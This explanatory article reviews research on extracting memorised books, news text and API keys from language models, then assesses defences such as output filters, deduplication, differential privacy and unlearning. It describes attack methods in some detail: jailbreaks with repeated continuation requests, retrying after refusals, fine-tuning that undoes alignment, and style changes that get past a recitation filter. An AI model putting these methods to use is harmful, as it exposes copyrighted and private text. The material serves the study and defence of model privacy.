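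A low percentage can still mean a lot of text. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0 percent of *Harry Potter*, or about 3,200 words. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that book is much longer, so the total was about 3,700 words. The table gives the longest single passage each model reproduced from four of the books, with the cost of the second phase.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
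|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter novel | 6,658 words, $119.97 | 821 words, $1.37 | 9,070 words, $2.44 | 6,337 words, $8.16 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 words, $55.41 | 474 words, $0.19 | 448 words, $0.38 | 275 words, $77.12 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 words, $134.87 | 205 words, $0.16 | 571 words, $0.52 | 1,816 words, $23.40 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 words, $124.49 | None, $0.16 | 138 words, $0.36 | 836 words, $42.36 |

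Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against reading the table as a ranking of the four models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, partly to avoid setting off filters, and mostly report the single run that extracted the most. They used a jailbreak on only two of the models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried nine combinations of two settings, and the amount of Harry Potter they recovered varied widely. No combination was best for every book. A fair comparison would need many more runs under the same conditions.

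Ranking models by how much text was extracted could be misleading, as GPT-4.1 shows. It always refused to continue at some point, and everything the team extracted from it in the main experiments came from a book's first chapter. Its low scores therefore partly measure when it began refusing rather than how much it had memorised. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, but an attacker would need to already have the opening sentence of every chapter to do this.

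Guardrails also blocked some requests to other models. Early runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered a filter against reciting copyrighted text, and the API (the interface through which programs use the model) returned empty answers until the researchers changed their settings and wording. Grok 3 refused only once in the reported runs, at the 24th request to continue *1984*. Otherwise, the researchers could often send hundreds of consecutive requests for the next part of a famous novel without being blocked.

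### What it costs, and how providers responded

Cooper, one of the book study's two lead authors, considers cost important in assessing the threat, since a possible but very expensive attack may attract few attackers. Jailbreaking was cheap. Most of the money went on the many requests to continue, especially with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where long conversations cost much more.

Part of the expense follows from the method. Each request includes the text written so far, so the model has to read more every time. If each of k requests adds r tokens, the model reads about

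r × k² / 2

tokens in total, apart from the instructions. Extracting a book twice as long with answers of the same length therefore takes about four times as much reading. The Harry Potter run took 480 requests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52 on Grok 3.

Extracting a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120 and left small errors, so it is not a practical way to avoid buying the book. The researchers acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate one. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three quarters of the same novel for less than the price of a coffee in many cities. Extraction could be more worthwhile for private text, such as a company's internal documents, which may not be available anywhere else. But an attacker would need to know how such a document began, and the model is less likely to have memorised a text that appeared only once in its training data.

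On 9 September 2025, the team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, and gave them 90 days before publication. The first three acknowledged the message. On 29 November, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. They don't claim that their report was the reason, and companies often retire old models. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some systems.

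### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a similar test of book extraction on a model released in 2026. Releases that year included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code. The 2025 results are a poor guide to these models. Larger models tend to memorise more, but providers may also have changed their training data, refusals or filters since then.

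The closest thing to a test looked for API keys rather than passages from books. API keys are long random strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services, and developers sometimes leave them in published code. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such keys from models that reveal only their written answers. They collected a model's answers to coding prompts, trained a small model to imitate them, and searched the small model for likely keys. This reduces the number of requests to the target model, which could otherwise be expensive or set off abuse detection.

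The team tested its method on three open models that it had fine-tuned on code containing 100 real keys from each of five services. On average, the method recovered between 35 and 49 of each 100 keys, compared with 28 to 44 for direct questioning. It also produced many false keys. In one set of tests, about 24 percent of the plausible candidates for Google keys were genuine, but only about 2 percent of those for OpenAI keys were. These rates come from models that had just been fine-tuned on the keys, so they can't be applied to a commercial model.

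Zhao and colleagues also report six keys from models they had not trained: three from Alibaba's Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3. GPT-Codex 5.3 is probably from early 2026, since *Beyond Passing Tests* dates GPT-5.2 Pro to December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro to March 2026. The researchers found all six keys on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model is very unlikely to guess such strings, so the matches are good evidence of memorisation.

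Six examples are too few to show how often this happens, and for ethical reasons the team did not test whether the keys still worked. All six were on public pages, so an attacker could have found them with an ordinary search. The leak would be more serious if a model output a key that its owner had deleted from GitHub, because a search would no longer find it.

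## Does fine-tuning bring back text that alignment had suppressed?

The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT suggested that alignment training hides memorised text without erasing it. If so, further training should be able to expose that text, and researchers have done this with models from several developers, though they disagree about how much can be recovered. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books, but most of the text behind its coverage figures consists of matches only five to nine words long.

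### How text can stay in the weights unseen

The loss in alignment training depends on how the model replies to users and doesn't measure whether the model could still recite a novel in some other setting. As long as the model doesn't recite the novel in a chat, training has no further effect on its memory of the text except by accident.

A simplified model makes the idea easier to test. Let m be the probability that a model produces a certain passage when it is continuing text as a base model does, and let c be the probability that it behaves this way at all. The chance of seeing the passage is then

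q = c × m.

Suppose that m is 60 percent and alignment reduces c to 0.1 percent. Then q is 0.06 percent, or about one answer in 1,700, although m hasn't changed. Fine-tuning that raises c again would expose every passage with a high m, including passages from books unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Real models have no single switch of this kind, but researchers can test the prediction if they keep the target text out of the fine-tuning data, where the model could otherwise have learned it.

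### Turning ChatGPT back into a text predictor

The ICLR version of the 2023 ChatGPT study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), includes a fine-tuning attack alongside the repeated-word prompt. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to undo the model's conversational training. Liu and colleagues report that this returned the model to plain text completion, and that the team then prompted it with random text or the openings of real documents. Cooper, a co-author of the study, gives the example of *New York Times* articles, pieces of which the fine-tuned model reproduced. The team counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. The attack changes only the attacker's own copy of the model, so other ChatGPT users would not notice it.

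The two attacks together recovered thousands of training examples, but the repeated-word prompt alone could account for them, so the total is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. Ko and colleagues later tried the fine-tuning attack on two aligned Llama models without using any of the models' training data. They report that it succeeded in 2.8 percent of responses from the 70-billion-weight model and 1.0 percent from the 8-billion-weight one. Their own method, which fine-tunes on mismatched answers, reached much higher rates. Fine-tuning clearly can expose memorised text, but how much it exposes depends heavily on what the attacker trains the model to do and how they prompt it afterwards.

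### From plot summaries to passages of novels

Liu and colleagues chose a task that a company selling writing software might legitimately train a model to do. They cut novels and other books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. Each fine-tuning example paired a summary with the original excerpt, so the model learned to expand a summary into prose in a named author's style. They tested the model on summaries of a book it had not seen during fine-tuning and collected 100 answers to each summary.

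They did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 different authors, they fine-tuned the models only on the novels of Haruki Murakami.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the instruction by writing a new passage with the right plot, and its longest match with any of the 81 books was 26 words. Alignment had therefore taught the model to write its own version of copyrighted text, as well as to refuse requests for it. After fine-tuning, the longest verbatim run in a single answer was more than 460 words. The version of GPT-4o trained on Murakami reproduced 445 consecutive words of *Fifty Shades of Grey* and 394 of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Murakami's novels don't contain those passages, so the model must have memorised them before fine-tuning.

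Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, so the effect doesn't seem specific to Murakami. The team also tried different fine-tuning data while testing on one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but simple machine-written stories worked much less well. In the table, coverage is the paper's measure of how much of the book the answers matched, and the results for synthetic stories are the ones Cooper cites.

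| Model | Trained on Murakami: coverage | Longest passage in one answer | Trained on synthetic stories: coverage | Longest passage in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 425 words | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 326 words | 28.2% | 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6% | 244 words | 20.3% | 90 words |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when its data overlaps with the model's pretraining data. Woolf's novels are almost certainly in that data for all three models, while the synthetic stories are probably not. But the two sets also differ in style. Cooper points out that training on real literary prose might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into book-like wording, whether or not it had memorised the book. Fine-tuning on well-written fiction published after the models' training cutoffs would distinguish the two explanations,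 because that fiction would have the literary style without the overlap. Overlap can't be strictly necessary, since Gemini and DeepSeek produced passages of 64 and 90 words after training on synthetic stories.

### What the coverage figure counts

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation. The objection is to coverage, the source of the 85 to 90 percent claim. To calculate it, a program compares every answer with the whole book and finds each run of at least five consecutive words that appears in both. It removes any five-word stretch that was also in the prompt and keeps what remains if that is still at least five words long. If the surviving matches from all the answers touch |C| of the book's |B| word positions, then

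coverage = |C| / |B|.

Five words is far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and because the program splits contractions, some matches contain fewer than five English words. Cooper counted 24 of the 243 book-model combinations that had coverage between 20 and 51 percent but no matching passage longer than 20 words in any answer about the right excerpt.

The results for GPT-4o after training on Murakami show how little coverage reveals about the length of the copied text.

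| Test book | Coverage | Longest passage in one answer | Separate passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 69.2% | 444 words | 1,256 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |

*Between the World and Me* and *The Client* have similar coverage, but only the first gives good evidence of memorisation. For *The Client*, a John Grisham thriller, the fine-tuned model's longest match with the book was no longer than matches the untuned GPT-4o had produced for some other titles.

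Cooper was writing about an earlier version of the paper, which didn't report match lengths. The revised version reports them by assigning each covered word to the longest match that includes it.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, trained on Murakami | Share of covered words, trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
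| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

This breakdown largely supports Cooper. The 37-word standard falls within the third row, so between 5.6 and 11.7 percent of the covered words in the Murakami experiment would meet it. Coverage in that experiment averaged 48.5 percent, so matches long enough to count as extraction made up very roughly 3 to 6 percent of a book. For models trained on the same author, coverage averaged 35.2 percent, and such matches made up about 1 percent of a book.

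The two experiments tested different books, so they don't show that training on a different author works better. The Murakami test set included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and coverage rose with the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70).

The models had also memorised a few books more heavily than the averages suggest. In GPT-4o's answers, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In Gemini's, they covered 41.6 percent of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. In all but five of the 243 combinations, such long matches made up no more than about 35 percent of the coverage.

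The reliability of the *Coraline* figure depends on how the program formed its long matches. Elsewhere, the paper reports both the longest passage in a single answer and the longest block left after merging the matches from every answer. Merging can join short overlapping fragments into a passage that no answer contained. For *Coraline*, the longest single passage was 394 words and the longest merged block was 1,785. The paper doesn't specify which kind its breakdown by length uses, but the wording suggests individual matches, since a word can belong to several of those but to only one merged block. If the breakdown used merged blocks, 68.9 percent would overstate how much unbroken text the model wrote. Even then, the 249 separate passages of more than 20 words would be hard to explain without extensive memorisation.

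### Could the summaries have given the wording away?

The prompts contained no long quotations, but each summary gave the events of an excerpt in order, along with many of its names. A model could combine these into a phrase from the book without having memorized it. In an example Cooper made up, the book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A competent writer could easily write the same eight words. The program would count them, because no five of them appear consecutively in the summary.

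Cooper also found an instruction in the released code, not mentioned in the paper, for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and skip no detail. The code for the other two models apparently had no such instruction, so their coverage is hard to compare with GPT-4o's.

In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much of each excerpt its summary revealed. On average, a summary contained about 20 percent of an excerpt's content words and 57 percent of its names. They then checked whether summaries that revealed more led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the strongest correlation was 0.08, which would account for less than 1 percent of the variation.

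The dispute is about matches of five to nine words, which a correlation with the longest match for each excerpt barely tests. The test is good evidence about long matches, but Cooper already agrees that leaked wording can't explain a 200-word passage. The correlation could be close to zero even if every summary leaked enough wording to produce a few short matches.

Another result in the paper is better evidence against leakage, at least for matches of more than 20 words. In 39.9 percent of these matches for GPT-4o, 21.1 percent for Gemini and 14.3 percent for DeepSeek, the model reproduced text from a part of the book that the prompt hadn't summarised. Prompts seldom supply the wording of scenes they don't summarise. One excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. The excerpts from unsummarised parts tended to resemble the one the prompt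 summarised, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models link memorised passages by meaning.

### A hundred answers to every summary

Collecting many answers makes accidental matches more likely. A book with 300 excerpts gives 30,000 answers, about 100 times as much text as the book, and a phrase counts if it appears in just one answer. An ordinary phrase with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one answer has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 independent answers. If the phrase occurs six times in the book, the program marks all six places as covered.

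Combining 100 attempts with a five-word minimum inflates the total, because matches that short can occur by chance. Other studies of memorisation also allow many attempts, but they require each match to be too long for chance to explain. For a 200-word passage, sampling 100 times makes the team more likely to find a real match and barely raises the risk of a false one.

A negative control, using novels published after the models' training cutoffs, would show how large the inflation is. Cooper criticises the earlier version of the paper for lacking such a test. The revision adds two controls, but neither is exactly this test.

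In one control, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books and found average coverage of only 0.9 percent. In the other, they scored fine-tuned models' answers about one book against a different book, and coverage averaged 11.1 percent. They call the 11.1 percent figure the chance floor and note that it is well below their main results, but it is nearly a third of the 35.2 percent average for models trained on the same author. Because the summaries described the wrong book, this control also leaves out any matches that a summary of the right book would have helped the model write. The floor for an unseen book with its own summaries must therefore be higher, perhaps by a lot.

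The second control also suggests that fine-tuning raises coverage for reasons unrelated to memory. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7 percent on the same 30 books, even though its summaries described the right books. Fine-tuned models writing about the wrong book scored 11.1 percent. They had probably learned to write more like novelists, who share many short phrases. The severalfold increase in coverage that the paper reports is therefore partly due to a change of style.

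Agreement between the three models has a similar weakness. Their coverage was correlated across books, at 0.90 or higher, and they covered largely the same words. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of shared training data, which is likely. But all three models also received the same summaries and could produce the same common phrases. The comparison would be more convincing if it used only the long passages.

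### The cost of a scattered book

The paper suggests that users could extract substantial parts of a book "with little effort" and that the results could substitute for the original. Cooper disputes this, partly because of the cost, which the earlier version didn't report. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone would have cost $11,500 to $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 for each of the 81 books, compared with about $300 in total for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues themselves say they tested only one model before fine-tuning because of the cost of running so many books.

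The money would not buy a readable copy of the book. The covered words are scattered through thousands of answers, mixed with invented text and often out of order, so only someone with the book could pick them out. GPT-4o also wrote each summary from the excerpt, so a person without the book would have to find equally detailed summaries elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues' method, by contrast, needed only a book's opening lines and recovered most of a Harry Potter novel in sequence for about $120. An attacker who wanted just a few long passages could get them with far fewer than 100 answers per excerpt, so the leak that matters most to an author or a company would cost less than Cooper's estimate, which covers the whole experiment.

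### One model before and after alignment

OpenAI and Google don't publish the base versions of their models, so outside researchers can't check how much text GPT-4o or Gemini would have reproduced before alignment. Meta released both the base and the aligned weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on the same books, then fine-tuned the aligned one on Murakami.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
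|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After alignment training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Aligned model after fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

This is the most direct test of whether alignment suppresses text or erases it. The base model's output included a matching block of up to 2,680 words. The prompts asked for only 300 to 500 words at a time, so the program probably built the block from several answers, but a match of that length can't be chance. Alignment then reduced coverage to near the level of GPT-4o before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on an unrelated novelist's work restored most of it. Two French novels followed the same pattern even though all the fine-tuning text was in English, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned common English phrases.

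This comparison also uses coverage, so changes in style probably exaggerate both the fall and the recovery. The recovery was incomplete. Alignment may have erased some of the text, or fine-tuning on Murakami may have failed to bring it out. The experiment supports the claim that much of the memorised text survives alignment, but it can't establish that all of it does.

### Private text and honest customers

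There is less evidence about personal data. Liu and colleagues cite two studies as showing a similar effect when developers fine-tune on text containing personal details. One of them, *Privacy Collapse*, didn't measure memorisation, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning uncovers memorised phone numbers. If alignment hides personal details the way it hides novels, fine-tuning should expose some of them too, but the book experiments didn't test this.

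A customer can bring back memorised text without intending to. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write in a favourite author's style could unknowingly publish sentences copied from that author or another. The company with the support tickets faces less risk of this, because its chatbot's users ask about bills rather than request fiction. Its fine-tuning could still weaken whatever had kept the model from reproducing memorised text, much as fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

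A provider that screens uploads for harmful content would find little harmful in Virginia Woolf's novels paired with plot summaries. Output filters have a better chance of stopping copied text, because fine-tuning doesn't change them. Gemini's recitation filter blocked many answers and lowered some of Gemini's scores, but it was far from complete. *Sapiens* was among the books it blocked, yet Gemini still produced 445 consecutive words from that book.

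## What keeps memorised text from leaking?

Text is safest from leaking if the model never memorises it, because every later measure leaves something for an attacker to recover. Developers nevertheless rely heavily on refusals and output filters. Most also remove repeated text before training, which reduces memorisation but doesn't rule it out. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, but the largest open model trained with it from the start scores about as well as models from several years earlier.

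### Refusals

Trained refusals help only when the model detects a request for copyrighted or private text. A demand for the first chapter of a famous novel is easy to detect, but a request to repeat a word forever, or to turn a plot summary into prose, doesn't look like a request for memorised text. Accidental leaks are even harder to prevent this way, because the user hasn't asked for the text.

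Refusals also vary from one attempt to the next. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and later comply with an identical one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals depended partly on technical settings unrelated to the book. If the attempts are independent, a model that refuses 99 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of complying at least once in 300 attempts. At a 99.9 percent refusal rate, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, which a program can still make easily. A provider may gain more from detecting and blocking accounts that send thousands of near-identical requests than from training slightly firmer refusals.

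### Filters that look for protected text

An output filter compares the model's answer with a store of protected text, so the wording of the user's request doesn't matter. Google runs one on Gemini, and Google Cloud's reference pages list "RECITATION" among the reasons a model may stop generating. When the filter stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model returned an empty answer along with the book's title and the start and end positions of the match. The filter was still in use in June 2026, when a developer posted a log of such a stop on Google's forum under the title *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*.

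Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that run Gemini. The filter needs some record of each book, but that record could be fingerprints instead of readable text. Developers also have a legal reason to run such filters. A May 2025 report by the US Copyright Office, which Liu and colleagues cite, said that effective limits on output can count in a developer's favour when a court decides whether training on protected works was fair use.

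A filter of this kind can't distinguish a user's own text from someone else's. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, the developer Halas complained that Gemini refused to translate pages from Halas's own website and cited those pages as the source. Someone replied on the forum that the check couldn't be switched off.

Near copies are a bigger problem. In 2022 GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that small style changes in a prompt carried over into Copilot's answer, so the same program could get past the filter because its text no longer matched exactly. Sometimes the filter failed even when nobody was trying to get past it, because the model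 had changed some spacing or capital letters.

Copilot's filter was secret, so the team built a stricter one, MemFree, and tested it on GPT-Neo models. Before the model writes a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data. If it would, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, so the model has to choose another. The runs are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags one that isn't there. A filter covering the frequently repeated runs in an 800-gigabyte training set took up 1.6 gigabytes.

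MemFree blocks every exact copy of a stored run of tokens, but the models still produced recognisable copies. When the filter blocked a token, a model might misspell the word or write "&" for "and", then continue the original passage. Changing every tenth token breaks up all the ten-token runs, so a 50-token passage can pass with five changes and remain 90 percent identical. Even without a filter, the models produced many near copies. Counting these along with the exact copies as much as doubled the number of passages that appeared memorised.

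A filter can ignore some of these differences. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had extracted from novels. An exact search missed about 90 percent of passages longer than 150 words, but a search that ignored capital letters and punctuation missed only about 13 percent. Synonyms and inserted words are harder to ignore, and a filter that matches more loosely will more often block text that was not copied.

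No matching rule helps with text that the provider hasn't listed. A provider can list famous books because it knows which they are and can get copies, but to list private phone numbers it would first have to collect them, and the list would itself be a target for theft. MemFree's small filter held only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data, so it would have missed a number from a single support ticket. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, which is feasible, but a reply that gave the number in a new sentence might still not match any stored run.

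Providers can also check for certain kinds of text. *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, a documentation page for GeminiEx, an independent software library for Gemini, lists sensitive personal information as a separate reason for stopping a response. Such a check presumably uses the text's form and context, so it could catch a number that nobody had listed.

### Removing repeated text before training

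Models memorise repeated text most readily, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting the repeats. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. C4's makers had already removed some duplicates.

The team tried two methods of removing duplicates. One used a suffix array to find and remove repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. The other found pairs of documents with similar wording and kept one document from each pair. The team trained models with 1.5 billion weights on each version of C4 and had them write 100,000 passages without a prompt. The table gives the share of the output that belonged to a copied string of at least 50 tokens.

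| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Similar documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Either deduplication method cut copying at least tenfold after one pass over the training data, and the models predicted new text about as well as before or better. After a second pass, copying increased in both models trained on deduplicated data. Each model was trained only once, so the increase could be noise, but it is plausible because a second pass repeats every document. Developers also reintroduce repetition deliberately, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best pages.

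Near-duplicates limit what either method can do. To compare documents, Lee and colleagues split each one into overlapping runs of five tokens. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair in full would take far too long, so the program used a shortcut that picked out a pair for closer inspection with probability

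1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

This comes to 99.5 percent for a similarity of 0.8, 30 percent for 0.7 and 1.6 percent for 0.6. Two pages that share one long paragraph but differ elsewhere would therefore usually escape detection. The search for repeated strings would find that paragraph only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical.

Text that both methods miss still adds to memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added made-up 100-token passages, and altered copies of them, to the training data of four small models. They then worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same memorisation. A copy with 10 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted as 0.13 to 0.19. It made little difference whether the replacements preserved the meaning, so memorisation depends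 mainly on shared wording.

*Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, explains why the 50-token rule misses such copies. Four evenly spaced changes to a 100-token passage are enough to leave no identical run of 50 tokens. In the Pile, the training data for Pythia and GPT-Neo, almost 30 percent of the repeated passages had at least one near copy that differed by four tokens or fewer.

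Near copies can outnumber exact ones. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a training set whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. They found that passages with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed by no more than about 10 percent. If each near copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy and the effects add up, deleting all the exact copies would still leave the equivalent of 1,800 exact copies. Few passages occur that often, so this applies more to boilerplate than to private messages.

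*FOLD* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicates has become the dominant way to clean text collections, but is difficult for very large ones that keep growing. More and colleagues extracted less text from Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, but made up some of the difference by combining different prompts and versions of a model, which had also increased the total for the ordinary models.

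Deduplication doesn't protect a phone number that appears only once in the support company's ticket archive. It could help if the company's software quotes the whole earlier conversation in every reply, since one number might then appear a dozen times.

### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy protects text that appears only once or a few times, which makes it a natural complement to a list of famous books. The basic form caps one record's effect on the probability of any training outcome at a factor of e^ε. A looser form adds a small allowance, δ, for rare cases that exceed this cap. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a training method M must then satisfy

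Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be the set of models from which a particular attack recovers the customer's phone number. The formula then limits how much including her record in the data can raise the attack's chance of success.

Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), an open model with 1 billion weights, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose that a ten-digit number appears in one sequence, and that an attacker would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting it from a model trained without that sequence. Since e² is about 7.4, the chance with the sequence included is at most

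7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than one in a billion. The limit holds for any attack. It also holds if the attacker fine-tunes the model on other text, because that adds no information about the number.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a sequence is repeated. Google's team notes that two copies of the same sequence count as separate records, so the limit applies once for each copy.

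| Sequences containing the number | Highest possible chance of recovering it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 in 10 billion |
| 5 | About 2.6 in a million |
| 10 | About 6 in 100 |
| 12 | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real attack would probably be much less successful. But the formal guarantee doesn't cover a whole novel, which fills about a hundred sequences even if the training data contains only one copy. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times.

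To get the guarantee, developers change how each training step works. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on sequence i. The program shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, adds up the gradients from all B sequences in the batch, and adds random noise:

step = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

Shortening the gradients limits each sequence's influence, and the noise hides what remains. Because the noise also hides useful information, developers use very large batches. Patterns shared by many sequences add up across a batch, while the noise stays about the same size. Although VaultGemma is a very small model, its batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Over 100,000 steps, that makes roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset.

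The team found no memorisation in about a million test passages. It gave the model 50 tokens of each and counted a continuation as memorised even if up to 10 percent of it was wrong. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation on this test. Training with differential privacy also made the model much less capable, as these scores on three standard tests show.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
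|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe, since VaultGemma used the recipe and data of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) includes a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, though it is twice as large. Each model wrote encyclopaedia articles, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.3 percent for Gemma 2 and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although the Wikipedia articles didn't exist when its training data was collected.

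The method loses facts because it treats a fact that appears in one document the same way as a secret that appears in one document, and the noise hides both. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε at 13 or lower, the model learned none of them even at that frequency. The models tended to write something false in place of the facts they had failed to learn.

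Differential privacy degrades a model less when the developer applies it only to fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles it hadn't seen. For articles about AI, the share of supported claims was 37.7 percent without differential privacy, 33.8 percent with ε at 16 and 31.6 percent with ε at 8. For science articles, the drop was under 3 points. This approach would suit the support company, which wants to protect its tickets and can't change the provider's pretraining. But the company would have to treat everything from one customer as a single record, or a customer who wrote ten times would get much weaker protection. The approach also wouldn't protect text the model memorised during pretraining.

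When Google released VaultGemma, it was the largest open model trained this way from the start, so we can only extrapolate how much this training would degrade a model hundreds of times larger. Google's team has fitted formulas that predict how the loss changes with model size, computing budget and noise. The formulas predicted VaultGemma's loss to within 1 percent, which is encouraging but doesn't test them at a much larger scale.

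### Removing text after training

If a customer asks the support company to delete her number, the clean solution is to remove the ticket and fine-tune again. For a small job that is affordable. Repeating the pretraining of a large model for each request isn't, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model to make it behave as though it had never seen certain text. A simple version trains the model to raise its loss on the text to forget while keeping the loss low on text it should retain:

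minimise L(retain) − λ L(forget),

where λ sets the balance between the two.

A model can satisfy this formula by becoming unlikely to produce the text in the tested setting, even if its weights still hold most of what it learned. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. In one study it describes, specially constructed prompts recovered 54 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The survey also warns that some attacks are powerful enough to make a model produce facts it never learned, so a successful attack doesn't always prove that unlearning failed.

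Tests that fine-tune the model again have the same difficulty. If the tester trains the model on the forgotten text itself, the model may just be learning it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a better design, in which the tester makes the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tunes it on some of them, and asks about the rest. Any correct answers must already have been in the weights, provided the facts used for fine-tuning don't reveal them. The paper cites a 2024 evaluation in which leading unlearning methods let more than 88 percent of the knowledge return.

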